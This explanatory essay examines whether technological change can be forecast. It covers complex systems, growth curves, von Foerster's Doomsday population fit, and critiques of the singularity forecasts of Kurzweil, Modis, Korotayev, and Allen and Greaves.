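# Can Technological Change Be Predicted? Complex Systems and the Limits of Forecasting Advanced Technology

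## Complex systems, growth curves and the kinds of forecast

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict how and when tools, machines and methods will change. Planners use it to decide how many power stations a country will need, firms use it to choose what to research, and writers on the far future use it to argue about machines more capable than people. They disagree about how much of it can work. Technology comes from millions of people, firms, devices and ideas acting on one another. Systems with many interacting parts, such as economies and the weather, tend to be predictable in some respects and nearly impossible to predict in others.

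The cost of a solar panel has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the 1970s, according to MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025). A 99 per cent fall over fifty years averages about 9 per cent a year, which halves the cost about every seven and a half years. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* tracks the price of panels without installation, in inflation-adjusted dollars per watt, from 1975 to 2024. On a logarithmic chart, these prices roughly follow a falling straight line, though they sometimes stalled or dropped sharply.

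The trend in solar prices came from many different kinds of innovation. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) linked particular innovations to the variables in a model of what a solar installation costs. Euronews (2025) reports that they identified 81 innovations since 1970. These include wire-sawing, which slices blocks of silicon into thin wafers with little waste, and faster permitting. The Santa Fe Institute, where one of the researchers is an external professor, gives a figure of close to 100 key innovations, many of them drawn from other technologies. An invention from outside the solar industry may still have been foreseen. But an engineer in 1975 who wanted to list the coming improvements would have had to follow many other industries, as well as changes in permitting, while one who wanted only to forecast the price could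 have worked from a record of past prices.

A total can be much steadier than the things that go into it, which raises the questions of how this happens and how widely it applies. Some writers think it applies to technology as a whole. Others expect growth to slow as it does in nature, deny that anyone can foresee new inventions, or hold that prediction fails once machines surpass people. They all rely on a few ideas about complex systems and growth curves.

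### Complex systems

The behaviour of a complex system depends on how its many parts interact, so nobody can work it out by studying each part separately. A mechanical watch has many parts, but it is complicated rather than complex. A watchmaker can take out a wheel, count its teeth and know what it will do when it goes back, because removing the wheel does not change it. A stock market is complex because traders react to one another. What each trader will pay for a share depends on the price, which depends on what the others will pay. Someone who interviewed every trader separately would still not know whether the market would crash the next day.

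The crash is an example of emergence, in which a whole behaves in a way that none of its parts does alone. A traffic jam is another example, since the jam moves backwards along the road while every car in it drives forwards. Calling behaviour emergent doesn't explain it, or settle whether someone who knew all the parts and all their interactions could work out what the whole would do.

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short, half-joking article in *Science* on world population, identifies the point at which knowledge of individuals is no longer enough to predict the whole population. It begins with a population that has unlimited food, no hazards and no harmful contact between individuals. The population's fate then follows from two properties of the individual, fertility and mortality. If these vary between individuals, the total is harder to calculate, but the difficulty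 is purely mathematical. Once individuals compete for food or face predators, their fertility and mortality depend on their surroundings, including how many other individuals there are, and facts about an isolated individual no longer settle anything about the population's long-run future.

The same article contains an example of coarse-graining, describing a system by a few averages or totals instead of by every part. Von Foerster and his co-authors ignore the population's ups and downs and replace each individual's fertility and mortality with means taken over all ages and several generations. Temperature similarly summarizes the motion of molecules, and dollars per watt summarizes the solar industry in one number that covers everything from wire saws to permits. A coarse-grained description works as long as the discarded detail has little effect on the quantities kept. That is plausible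 where many small deviations cancel out, but much less so where one deviation sets off others, as one bankruptcy does in a financial panic.

A system can be chaotic without being complex. It is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow until they swamp the forecast, even though its rule involves no chance. For example, a system might consist of one number between 0 and 1 and one rule, which is to double the number and drop any whole part. After nine steps, a start of 0.200 gives 0.400 and a start of 0.201 gives 0.912, because the initial gap of 0.001 doubles at every step.

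Lack of data limits forecasting less severely than chaos does. A forecaster who doesn't know how many solar panel factories are under construction can count them, and the forecast improves roughly in step with the count. In steady percentage growth, a starting figure that is 1 per cent too high makes every later figure 1 per cent too high. In the doubling game, a measurement ten times as precise extends the useful forecast by only three or four steps. But a system that is chaotic in detail can still have regular averages. We can forecast that January will be colder than July in Chicago, even though we can't forecast the temperature there on a given afternoon next January. Even a proof that single inventions are chaotic would therefore not by itself rule out forecasting the price per watt of solar panels.

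### Three growth equations

Once a forecaster has coarse-grained a technology to one number x, a growth equation gives the speed dx/dt at which x changes. The three equations that matter here differ in how the *percentage* growth rate changes as x grows. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) compares them in the same way.

A quantity x grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate r stays constant, so that dx/dt = rx. The solution is x = x₀·exp(rt), where x₀ is the starting value and t is the time in years. Whatever its size, x doubles every 0.693/r years, which is 6.9 years when r = 0.1 per year.

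In logistic growth, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), the percentage growth rate falls as x approaches a ceiling K. This produces an S-curve, with x growing almost exponentially at first, then more slowly, then levelling off. With x₀ = 1, r = 0.1 and K = 100, growth starts at 9.9 per cent a year, falls to 5 per cent when x reaches 50 in year 46, and then approaches zero. Biologists have fitted this curve reasonably well to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

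In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = ax², the percentage growth rate is ax, so it rises as x grows. With x₀ = 1 and a = 0.1, growth also starts at 10 per cent a year. But the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of exactly 10 years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
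| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 50 | 148 | 60 | no value |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value |

Only the hyperbolic equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Under dx/dt = ax², the inverse 1/x falls at the constant rate a from its starting value of 1/x₀, so it reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at t = 1/(ax₀). The exponential solution is finite for every finite t, and the logistic solution never exceeds K if it starts below it. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses this result to test for hyperbolic growth, which appears as a straight line falling toward zero when 1/x is plotted against time.

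In the first two columns of the table, the exponential and logistic curves stay within 2 per cent of each other for ten years. A forecaster with ten years of ordinary data therefore cannot tell whether growth has a ceiling, let alone whether that ceiling is 100 or 1,000.

*Doomsday* contains the best-known hyperbolic forecast. It argues that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population should grow faster in percentage terms, whereas flies in a bottle grow more slowly as their numbers rise. It fits a curve to 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. The curve misses the data by about 7 per cent on average and goes to infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day given, Friday 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the curve came closer than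 many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that growth fell behind it from about 1993. For mid-2023 the formula gives some 54 billion people, while the data Yakovenko uses give 8.06 billion. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* put the population at around 8.3 billion.

The population could not become infinite, so the formula had to fail before the date it gave, but the fit did not indicate when. The margin of five and a half years covered errors in estimating the curve's constants, on the assumption that the curve would continue to hold, which it did not. Later fits have the same weakness. Yakovenko finds the hyperbola only between 1700 and 2000, and replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. DeGeurin's figure is already above that, though Yakovenko fitted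 World Bank numbers, which run slightly below the UN's. Zaccone and Trachenko give one equation that contains all three kinds of growth as special or limiting cases. Depending on the sign of one constant, the population either becomes infinite, as early as 2053, or never does. They find that the sign changed around 1970, which a demographer in 1960 could not have predicted from the equation.

### From a mathematician's remark to the "singularity"

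Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point like the one at which the hyperbola breaks down. The word was first applied to technology in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, a Hungarian-American who helped to found both game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. He gave no equation or date. Ulam found most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading up to it amazingly correct, but his fear of another calamity straight afterwards wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power to make forecasts about robots. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician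 and novelist, tied the singularity to machines smarter than people in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made acceleration into a general law in 1999. By then the word was no longer being used in its mathematical sense, since Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth, which has no singularity.

### What a forecast may be about

*Doomsday* states in its subtitle that human population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years. Strictly speaking, this is a projection, which states what follows if a trend continues, rather than a forecast, which claims what will happen. A 1962 sequel, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists among the paper's follow-ups, returned to the difference. The 1960 article also treated the outcome as avoidable, since people could control their numbers, which at the time meant roughly halving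 the birth rate.

Forecasts proper differ in their subject. For solar power, a forecaster might try to answer any of six questions:

- How well will an existing technology perform? (What will a watt of panel cost in 2035?)
- How far will it spread? (What share of the world's electricity will come from panels by then?)
- What is physically possible? (How much of the sunlight falling on a cell can the cell turn into electricity, whoever builds it?)
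- Which invention comes next? (What will do for the panels of the 2030s what the wire saw did for earlier ones?)
- When will a named capability arrive? (In what year will someone sell a panel that converts half the sunlight falling on it?)
- What will the consequences be? (What happens to oil exporters, or to the price of farmland?)

People who argue about prediction often switch from one of these kinds of forecast to another. A price can follow a steady curve even if nobody could have named the wire saw in advance, so neither fact refutes the other. Kurzweil's claim is mainly about performance and Vinge's is mainly about consequences, so both could be right or both wrong.

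One author can also do well on one question and badly on another. In the same article that got population so wrong, von Foerster and his colleagues predicted that food technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. They made that forecast without naming any future invention, and DeGeurin grants that human ingenuity has so far kept the world mostly fed.

The question about physical possibility is somewhat different, because we can answer it from physics without any record of past trends. A solar cell with one light-absorbing material cannot convert much more than a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. A stack of several materials can in principle convert more than half. The panel in the fifth question is therefore physically possible, but it will need more than one absorbing layer, and we cannot predict from physics when it will arrive.

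## The view that overall progress is predictable although single inventions are not

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and music synthesizers, thinks that information technology in general follows the same pattern as the price of solar panels. He argues that nobody can name the coming inventions, but that their combined effect follows a smooth curve that forecasters can extend. He called this the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and has defended it ever since. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his predictions, based on this law, that machines will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will arrive in 2045.

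### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from a feedback loop in which people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, so each advance speeds up the ones after it. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain older ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website, adds a second loop, in which a technology attracts more investment as it gets cheaper and more useful, and progress speeds up again. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars by the time of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

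A short equation shows what the loops do. Let W stand for what people know about building computers. If computers help to extend that knowledge, and are as good as the knowledge behind them, then dW/dt = kW and growth is exponential. If spending also rises by a constant percentage g each year, the growth rate k turns into k·exp(gt), which gives

W = W₀·exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)].

Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. W grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. If investors instead spend in proportion to W, rather than raising their spending on a fixed schedule, the equation becomes dW/dt = aW², and W reaches infinity at a finite date, like the population in von Foerster's article. Whether the law has a mathematical singularity therefore depends on a guess about how investors spend. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves dispute the loop. They argue that a natural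 system gets harder to understand the further people study it, an effect they call the complexity brake, which would make k shrink as W grows.

Any single method eventually stops improving. Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to another, so overall performance keeps growing even though each method follows an S-curve. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that engineers would have to stop shrinking transistors by 2019, but he saw no reason for progress in computing to stall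 then.

Computing changed its underlying technology four times in a century, which is a good record, but it doesn't show that a replacement always appears. Airliners cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s, because faster designs proved too expensive to run. Kurzweil limits his strongest claims to information technology, though he expects it to eventually underlie everything of value.

### The comparison with a gas

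In January 2006, three Icelanders asked Kurzweil about predicting the future. His reply, why.is' *Is there some way to predict the future?*, compares technology with a gas to explain how the whole can be predictable if no single project is. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, because it keeps colliding with others, but the laws of thermodynamics very reliably predict the properties of the whole gas. Similarly, he wrote, nobody could say how the wireless standards of the day (WiMAX, CDMA and 3G) would fare, but the overall capability of information technology was predictable. Most phone companies later adopted LTE, which he had not listed.

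The comparison with a gas relies on averaging. Suppose a total is the sum of N independent contributions of the same expected size, and each typically differs from that size by 100 per cent. The deviations mostly cancel, so the total is typically off by a fraction 1/√N. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so its pressure fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred billion. If the 81 innovations in solar power had been equal and independent, their total effect would typically have differed from its expected size by 11 per cent, so a forecast of it would have been useful but much less precise than one for a gas.

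Inventions contribute unequally and are not independent. If one of the 81 supplied half of the total improvement, the total would be about as uncertain as the sum of four equal inventions. Shared shocks also make the total harder to predict, because a war, a recession or a shortage of purified silicon hits many projects at once and their deviations no longer cancel. If ρ is the correlation between any two contributions, the typical deviation of the total is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which never falls below √ρ however large N becomes.

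| Contributions to the total | Typical deviation, N = 81 | Typical deviation, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 11% | 0.1% |
| Independent, but one supplies half | 50% | 50% |
| Equal, with a correlation of 0.1 | 33% | 32% |

If one invention dominates or projects are even weakly correlated, overall progress is hardly more predictable with a million projects than with 81. Both conditions have occurred in the chip industry. LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes how the number of firms making the most advanced chips fell as costs rose, and how disruptions to chip production during the Covid pandemic shut down assembly lines elsewhere.

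Kurzweil argues that overall progress can stay steady through shocks. Long Now (2005), a San Francisco foundation that promotes long-term thinking, reported a talk in which he showed a curve of American e-commerce revenues on which the dot-com boom and bust were not visible. At dinner afterwards he predicted that American restrictions on stem-cell research would not slow the field, because scientists could work abroad or find technical ways round them. If he is right, an obstacle to one project increases the effort that goes into others, so total progress can be steadier than it would be if projects were independent. But the dot-com example depends on measuring revenues rather than the share prices of internet companies, which did crash. Kurzweil attributes the crash to investors' inflated expectations and treats it as separate from the spread of the technology.

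Chip progress may also owe some of its smoothness to planning. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and chipmakers came to treat his observation as a schedule. LePoire calls the result almost self-fulfilling, since competitors could all plan around the same target. Kurzweil quotes a similar opinion from Randy Isaac of IBM, but rejects it in favour of his own law. Firms, unlike molecules, can coordinate. If they have kept to a curve because they agreed to, the curve should last as long as they can afford it, and the statistics of large numbers do little to explain it.

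Averaging also does not determine which curve the total will follow. The pressure of a sealed gas stays constant because the gas neither gains nor loses energy or molecules, but nothing comparable keeps a trend exponential. Kurzweil derives the exponential from feedback loops, which weaken the averaging argument because they make each invention depend on earlier ones. A lucky early breakthrough advances everything built on it, and later luck, spread over many more projects, does not cancel it. Two civilizations that started out identical could follow equally smooth curves and still be decades apart. The gas analogy cannot show how steady a particular trend is, so forecasters have to judge that from the record of past forecasts.

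### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil applies his law to far more than computers. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of method, now doubles every decade. He expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, although a rate that doubled smoothly every ten years would give about 14,800. To show that the acceleration is very old, he plots major events in the history of life and technology on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line.

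One of these charts uses data from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, who grouped events from thirteen sources into 28 milestones. The sources include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History and a private communication from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists all the milestones, from the Big Bang through the first multicellular life, a billion years ago, to three recent clusters. The first cluster, around 1900, includes modern physics, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. The second, around 1950, includes the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA. The third, around 1995, includes the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

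Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it, and that all 28 milestones are equally important. The added complexity is then one divided by the number of years to the next milestone. The cluster of 1950 scores 1/45, because the next milestone came 45 years later, in 1995. The calculation doesn't measure how much each milestone changed people's lives, so the results depend entirely on the choice of events and their dates.

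Kurzweil took the chart as evidence of exponential growth. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that the data follow a different curve. Andrey Korotayev, who works at HSE University in Moscow, turned each gap into a rate, in milestones per year, and fitted curves to the rates. The 2025 version of his analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives the best fit as

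y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the rate in year t. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. It accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, against 28 per cent for the best exponential. Kurzweil's book even contains a drawing of a hyperbola, a few pages after the milestones, to explain the word singularity.

On Korotayev's curve, the rate doubles each time the years remaining until 2029 halve. A doubling took about a thousand years starting from AD 29, but only 14 or 15 years starting from 2000. Kurzweil's doubling every decade is therefore not far from the curve for the years in which he was writing, but the doubling time can't have been constant throughout history. If the rate had always doubled every ten years, milestones in the early twentieth century would have been thousands of years apart.

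Korotayev reads 2029 as roughly an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to deceleration. He doesn't expect an infinite rate of change, or even a great acceleration, around that date. World population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the date at which that curve would have reached infinity, and he thinks the pace of change has begun to slow too. LePoire also expects a slowdown, and both base this on the analogy with population. The milestone data fit the accelerating curve almost perfectly up to the last gap between milestones and show no measurable sign of a slowdown.

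Modis draws yet another conclusion from his own list of milestones. He fits an S-curve to the accumulated complexity, finds it 50.1 per cent complete, and concludes that complexity is now at its peak and about to decline. His physical argument is an analogy with stirring cream into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before stirring and after the liquids have mixed, but hard to describe halfway through, and he proposes that the world's complexity will fall in the same way. But the cup's complexity falls because nothing enters it from outside, whereas sunlight constantly supplies the Earth with energy, and Modis himself calls the evolution covered by his milestones an open system. The analogy therefore doesn't support the S-curve, which leaves the fit as the only evidence for it.

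### The dates that have fallen due

Modis also fitted an exponential curve, to represent the view of those who believe in a singularity, and published the dates of the next five milestones under each of his curves. The middle column below shows the dates that Korotayev's formula implies if we start from 1995 and set each gap between milestones to one divided by the rate at the start of that gap.

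| Milestone | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Modis's S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2011 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2026 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2027 | 2515 |

Modis's exponential and Korotayev's hyperbola produce similar dates because they are nearly the same curve plotted on different axes. Modis plots complexity against milestone number, while Korotayev plots the rate against calendar time. When complexity grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, here about 2.1, each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. Infinitely many milestones then fit into a finite time, which on Modis's figures ended around 2021.

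Modis reports that none of the five milestones has appeared, and that there have been many small advances but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He has a stake in the answer, and nobody fixed in advance what would count. Someone determined to find a milestone around 2010 could group the smartphone with gene editing. It is much harder to find five between 2009 and 2021, each on a par with the entire 1950 cluster, and there cannot have been an infinite number. The exponential has failed when extended beyond 1995. Korotayev's hyperbola would have required four milestones by August 2026, which is hardly easier, though he expected the world to leave that curve. Kurzweil's own figure does no better, because if the rate has doubled every decade and produced one milestone between 1950 and 1995, it should have produced eight more by now.

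This doesn't confirm the S-curve, which predicts no milestone until 2033. Modis acknowledges that both of his curves describe the past about equally well, except at the most recent point. His exponential puts the gap after 1950 at about 29 years, but the gap in his list of milestones is 45 years. Most of the evidence for a peak therefore comes from one gap. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. If later historians date such a milestone to about 2023 instead, the gap since 1995 will be 28 years, which is twice what the exponential predicted but well below 38 years, the shortest gap on the S-curve.

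### Milestones chosen in hindsight

A more basic objection is that the acceleration may come from the people who make the lists. They know recent history in more detail than remote history, so they list more events from recent times, and the gaps between events shrink toward the present whatever the real pace of change. Kurzweil's list, for example, includes the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web, while Modis's has nothing between 1950 and 1995. Adding that one entry turns Modis's best evidence that acceleration is over into evidence of a burst of acceleration.

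Kurzweil replies that the trend doesn't depend on his selection. He plots fifteen lists by different authors, who chose by different criteria and often disagreed about dates, and the same line appears, only thicker. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, but a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov is a stronger case of independent agreement. Panov drew up his 20 turning points at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of his work or sharing any sources with him, and their lists match only loosely between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet Panov's list fits a hyperbola with almost the same constants and a singular date of 2027. Korotayev had strong doubts about how both men chose and dated events, and began to take their lists seriously only when he found this agreement.

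Independent lists are good evidence against one author's quirks but no evidence against a habit that all authors share, and a shared habit would be enough to produce the curve. If every compiler knows less about earlier times and names three or four events for each tenfold step back from the present, each gap will take up about half of the time between the earlier event and the date of writing. This pattern produces Korotayev's hyperbola, with a singular date close to the year of writing, so an encyclopaedist who worked this way in 1900 would have found a singularity near 1900.

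Modis's dates look very much like this. From the Big Bang to the aeroplane, every gap between events except the last takes up between 35 and 75 per cent of the time that remained until 2000. The fit also survives errors in the entries. Korotayev noticed that a popular version of the list dated the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago instead of 11,000, apparently through a misprint, and the 2024 list still has the earlier date. The curve is unaffected because another event is listed at 11,000 years ago. A real hyperbolic acceleration that happened to peak in our lifetime would produce the same pattern, so we can't distinguish the two explanations using a list made around 2000. Comparing lists made in different centuries could distinguish them, because if the acceleration were real, the lists would all point to the same date.

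Measurements that don't depend on choosing memorable events are more informative. World population is one, and its long hyperbolic growth suggests that at least some of the acceleration in human history was real. For the history of life, Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, measured the length of the functional, non-repeated DNA in the genomes of major groups of organisms. It grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 376 million years, perhaps with a slight acceleration. On the milestone curve, by contrast, the doubling time shrank from 2 billion years to 200 million between 4 billion and 400 million years ago. One difficulty is that Sharov and Gordon's trend, if extended backwards, reaches a single unit of DNA 9.7 billion years ago, long before the Earth existed. They conclude that life came here from space. They argue against other biologists, who think that the earliest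 evolution ran much faster than later evolution. If those biologists are right, a constant doubling time doesn't describe the history of life either.

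## The view that growth slows as it does in nature

Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but he expects the overall trend to keep accelerating. Modis (2012) thinks the overall trend is an S-curve too. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that growth in nature looks exponential only at first, and he applies the same rule to technology. Others expect a slowdown because discoveries get harder to make.

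### From rabbits to technologies

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply at a constant percentage rate r while there is plenty of grass. As their numbers rise, each rabbit gets less to eat, so fewer young survive and more adults die. The simplest assumption is that each extra rabbit lowers the percentage growth rate by the same amount c. With x rabbits, the growth rate is then r − cx, and growth stops when x reaches r/c. If we call that number K, we get the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). The ceiling K depends on the field, since twice as much grass would feed twice as many rabbits.

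Modis applies the equation to anything that passes from person to person. People hear a rumour from those who already know it, so its spread depends on how many people know it and how many don't. Sales of a new product can grow the same way, with each buyer bringing in others until few potential buyers are left. In 1971, J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry used the logistic curve to describe how new technologies spread through society.

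A forecaster can often estimate the ceiling on a product's spread in advance. In a country with 30 million households, at most 30 million can own a washing machine. When a new technology competes with an old one, as cars did with horses, its share of the market cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The biological model fits performance less well, because chips don't use up a limited resource as they get faster, the way grazing animals use up grass. Physics does set limits, such as the maximum efficiency of solar cells with a single light-absorbing material. But we can't tell from a limit alone whether progress will slow as engineers approach it or continue at full pace until they reach it. For many measures of performance, nobody knows what the limit is.

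### How early data hide the ceiling

A logistic curve at 10 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 90 per cent of its initial rate, because the rate is proportional to 1 − x/K, where x is the current size and K is the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster knows that a technology grew by exactly 10 per cent a year when it was small, and measures its growth again at size 10. If the new rate is g per cent a year, the ceiling is 10/(1 − g/10).

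| Growth measured now | Ceiling | Years until growth falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 50 | 14 |
| 8.5% | 67 | 17 |
| 9.0% | 100 | 22 |
| 9.5% | 200 | 29 |
| 9.9% | 1,000 | 46 |
| 10.0% | none | never |

If the true growth rate is 9 per cent, an error of one percentage point can make the ceiling look half as high as it is, or suggest there is no ceiling. Growth in most industries varies by more than one point from year to year, so a forecaster may be right that growth will slow but unable to say when.

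Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that we can still put bounds on the ceiling. He thinks that a process below 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society, just as rabbits can still eat a tree seedling at a tenth of its final height. By 13 per cent, the exponential that the S-curve initially followed is 15 per cent higher than the S-curve, a gap that is hard to overlook. A trend that is just starting to look explosive therefore has only a seven- to tenfold increase left.

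Both bounds are doubtful. A giant sequoia at a tenth of its final height is about 8 metres tall, too tall for rabbits to harm. The second bound is doubtful because forecasters don't know which exponential the S-curve started on. They have to fit one to the data, and the fitted exponential follows the data as growth slows. In Modis's own example of American oil, an exponential fits total output from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, even though the S-curve had reached about 20 per cent of its ceiling by 1951.

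In 2012 Modis also forecast that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would rise less than eightfold before levelling off. He took Intel's forthcoming Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors, as evidence that the slowdown had begun. By 2022 the best circuits had 114 billion, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022). That is 37 times as many as Poulson, compared with the 32 times that doubling every two years would have given. The circuit with 114 billion joined two pieces of silicon, but even one of them had 18 times as many transistors as Poulson.

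He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, before rising again much later. On that forecast, about 40 per cent of the world would have been online in 2022 even if every American and European had been connected, but the actual figure was about two-thirds.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone as important as the internet. His earlier S-curve had put the next milestone in 2033, so AI arrived at least eight years early. He still places the peak of complexity around the present, and now expects the next comparable milestone around 2050–2052.

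### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a cause of slowing that doesn't involve a full field or a full market. They published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument against human-level AI by 2045, which runs roughly as follows:

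1. Faster computers will not be enough, because human-level AI also needs much better software.
2. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding will come too slowly. Breakthroughs in brain science are irregular, and each level that scientists come to understand reveals a more complicated one beneath it. This is the complexity brake.
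4. Duplicating a brain also requires understanding, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch runs into the same brake, and research on AI did not appear to be speeding up exponentially.

The third step relies on the observation that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves assert rates of progress without measuring them. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, we can't conclude that 34 years will be too few without knowing how slow and how distant.

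Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, reprints much of his answer. He argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. If every neural circuit were unique, as he took Allen to claim, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. He concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come mostly from repeated patterns, and he estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognizing units. He also said that he wanted to learn how the brain's parts process information and use the same methods in AI, not to copy a whole brain without understanding it.

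The argument from the genome counts against the claim that every circuit is unique, but a short design can still produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and players who have studied the game for centuries still have more to learn about it.

Kurzweil and his critics agreed that matching human intelligence would require understanding the brain as well as building fast hardware. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil granted that a computer as fast as the brain would be only "an extremely fast calculator" without the right software, and he expected growing knowledge of the brain to help supply it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected this premise, pointing out that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand.

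Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but events have supported his general point. The language models of 2025 and 2026 are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers. Engineers train them to predict text and then reward them for good answers. These models write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although their makers had no deep scientific understanding of human cognition. Neuroscientists don't claim to have that understanding either. A neuroscientist interviewed for Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain* doubts that anyone will ever fully understand the brain.

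The complexity brake may therefore slow neuroscience without slowing AI, because engineers may not need to understand the mind to build AI, just as brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast. A defender of Allen and Greaves can reply that today's systems still lack some human abilities, and that these will require a theory of the mind. This claim is narrower than theirs, and we can't test it without knowing which abilities the defender means.

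### Falling research productivity

Allen and Greaves did not measure rates of progress, but economists have measured how much progress a given amount of research produces. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

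In their study of computer chips, Bloom and his co-authors measured output as the growth rate of transistor numbers that Gordon Moore observed, known as Moore's law. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that it halves about every 13 years.

Thorstad cites similar evidence from medicine and farming. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Some of that fall comes from stricter safety trials rather than a shortage of ideas. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar produced about half as much growth in yields.

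These studies are good evidence that discoveries get harder, but they don't show when growth will slow. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because the industry spent more on research. Suppose research in some industry takes up 0.1 per cent of world output, and spending on it must grow by 7 per cent a year to keep progress steady while the world economy grows by 3 per cent. Progress would slow immediately if the research budget were fixed, but if spending grew as needed, the industry could continue for about sixty years before research took up 1 per cent of world output.

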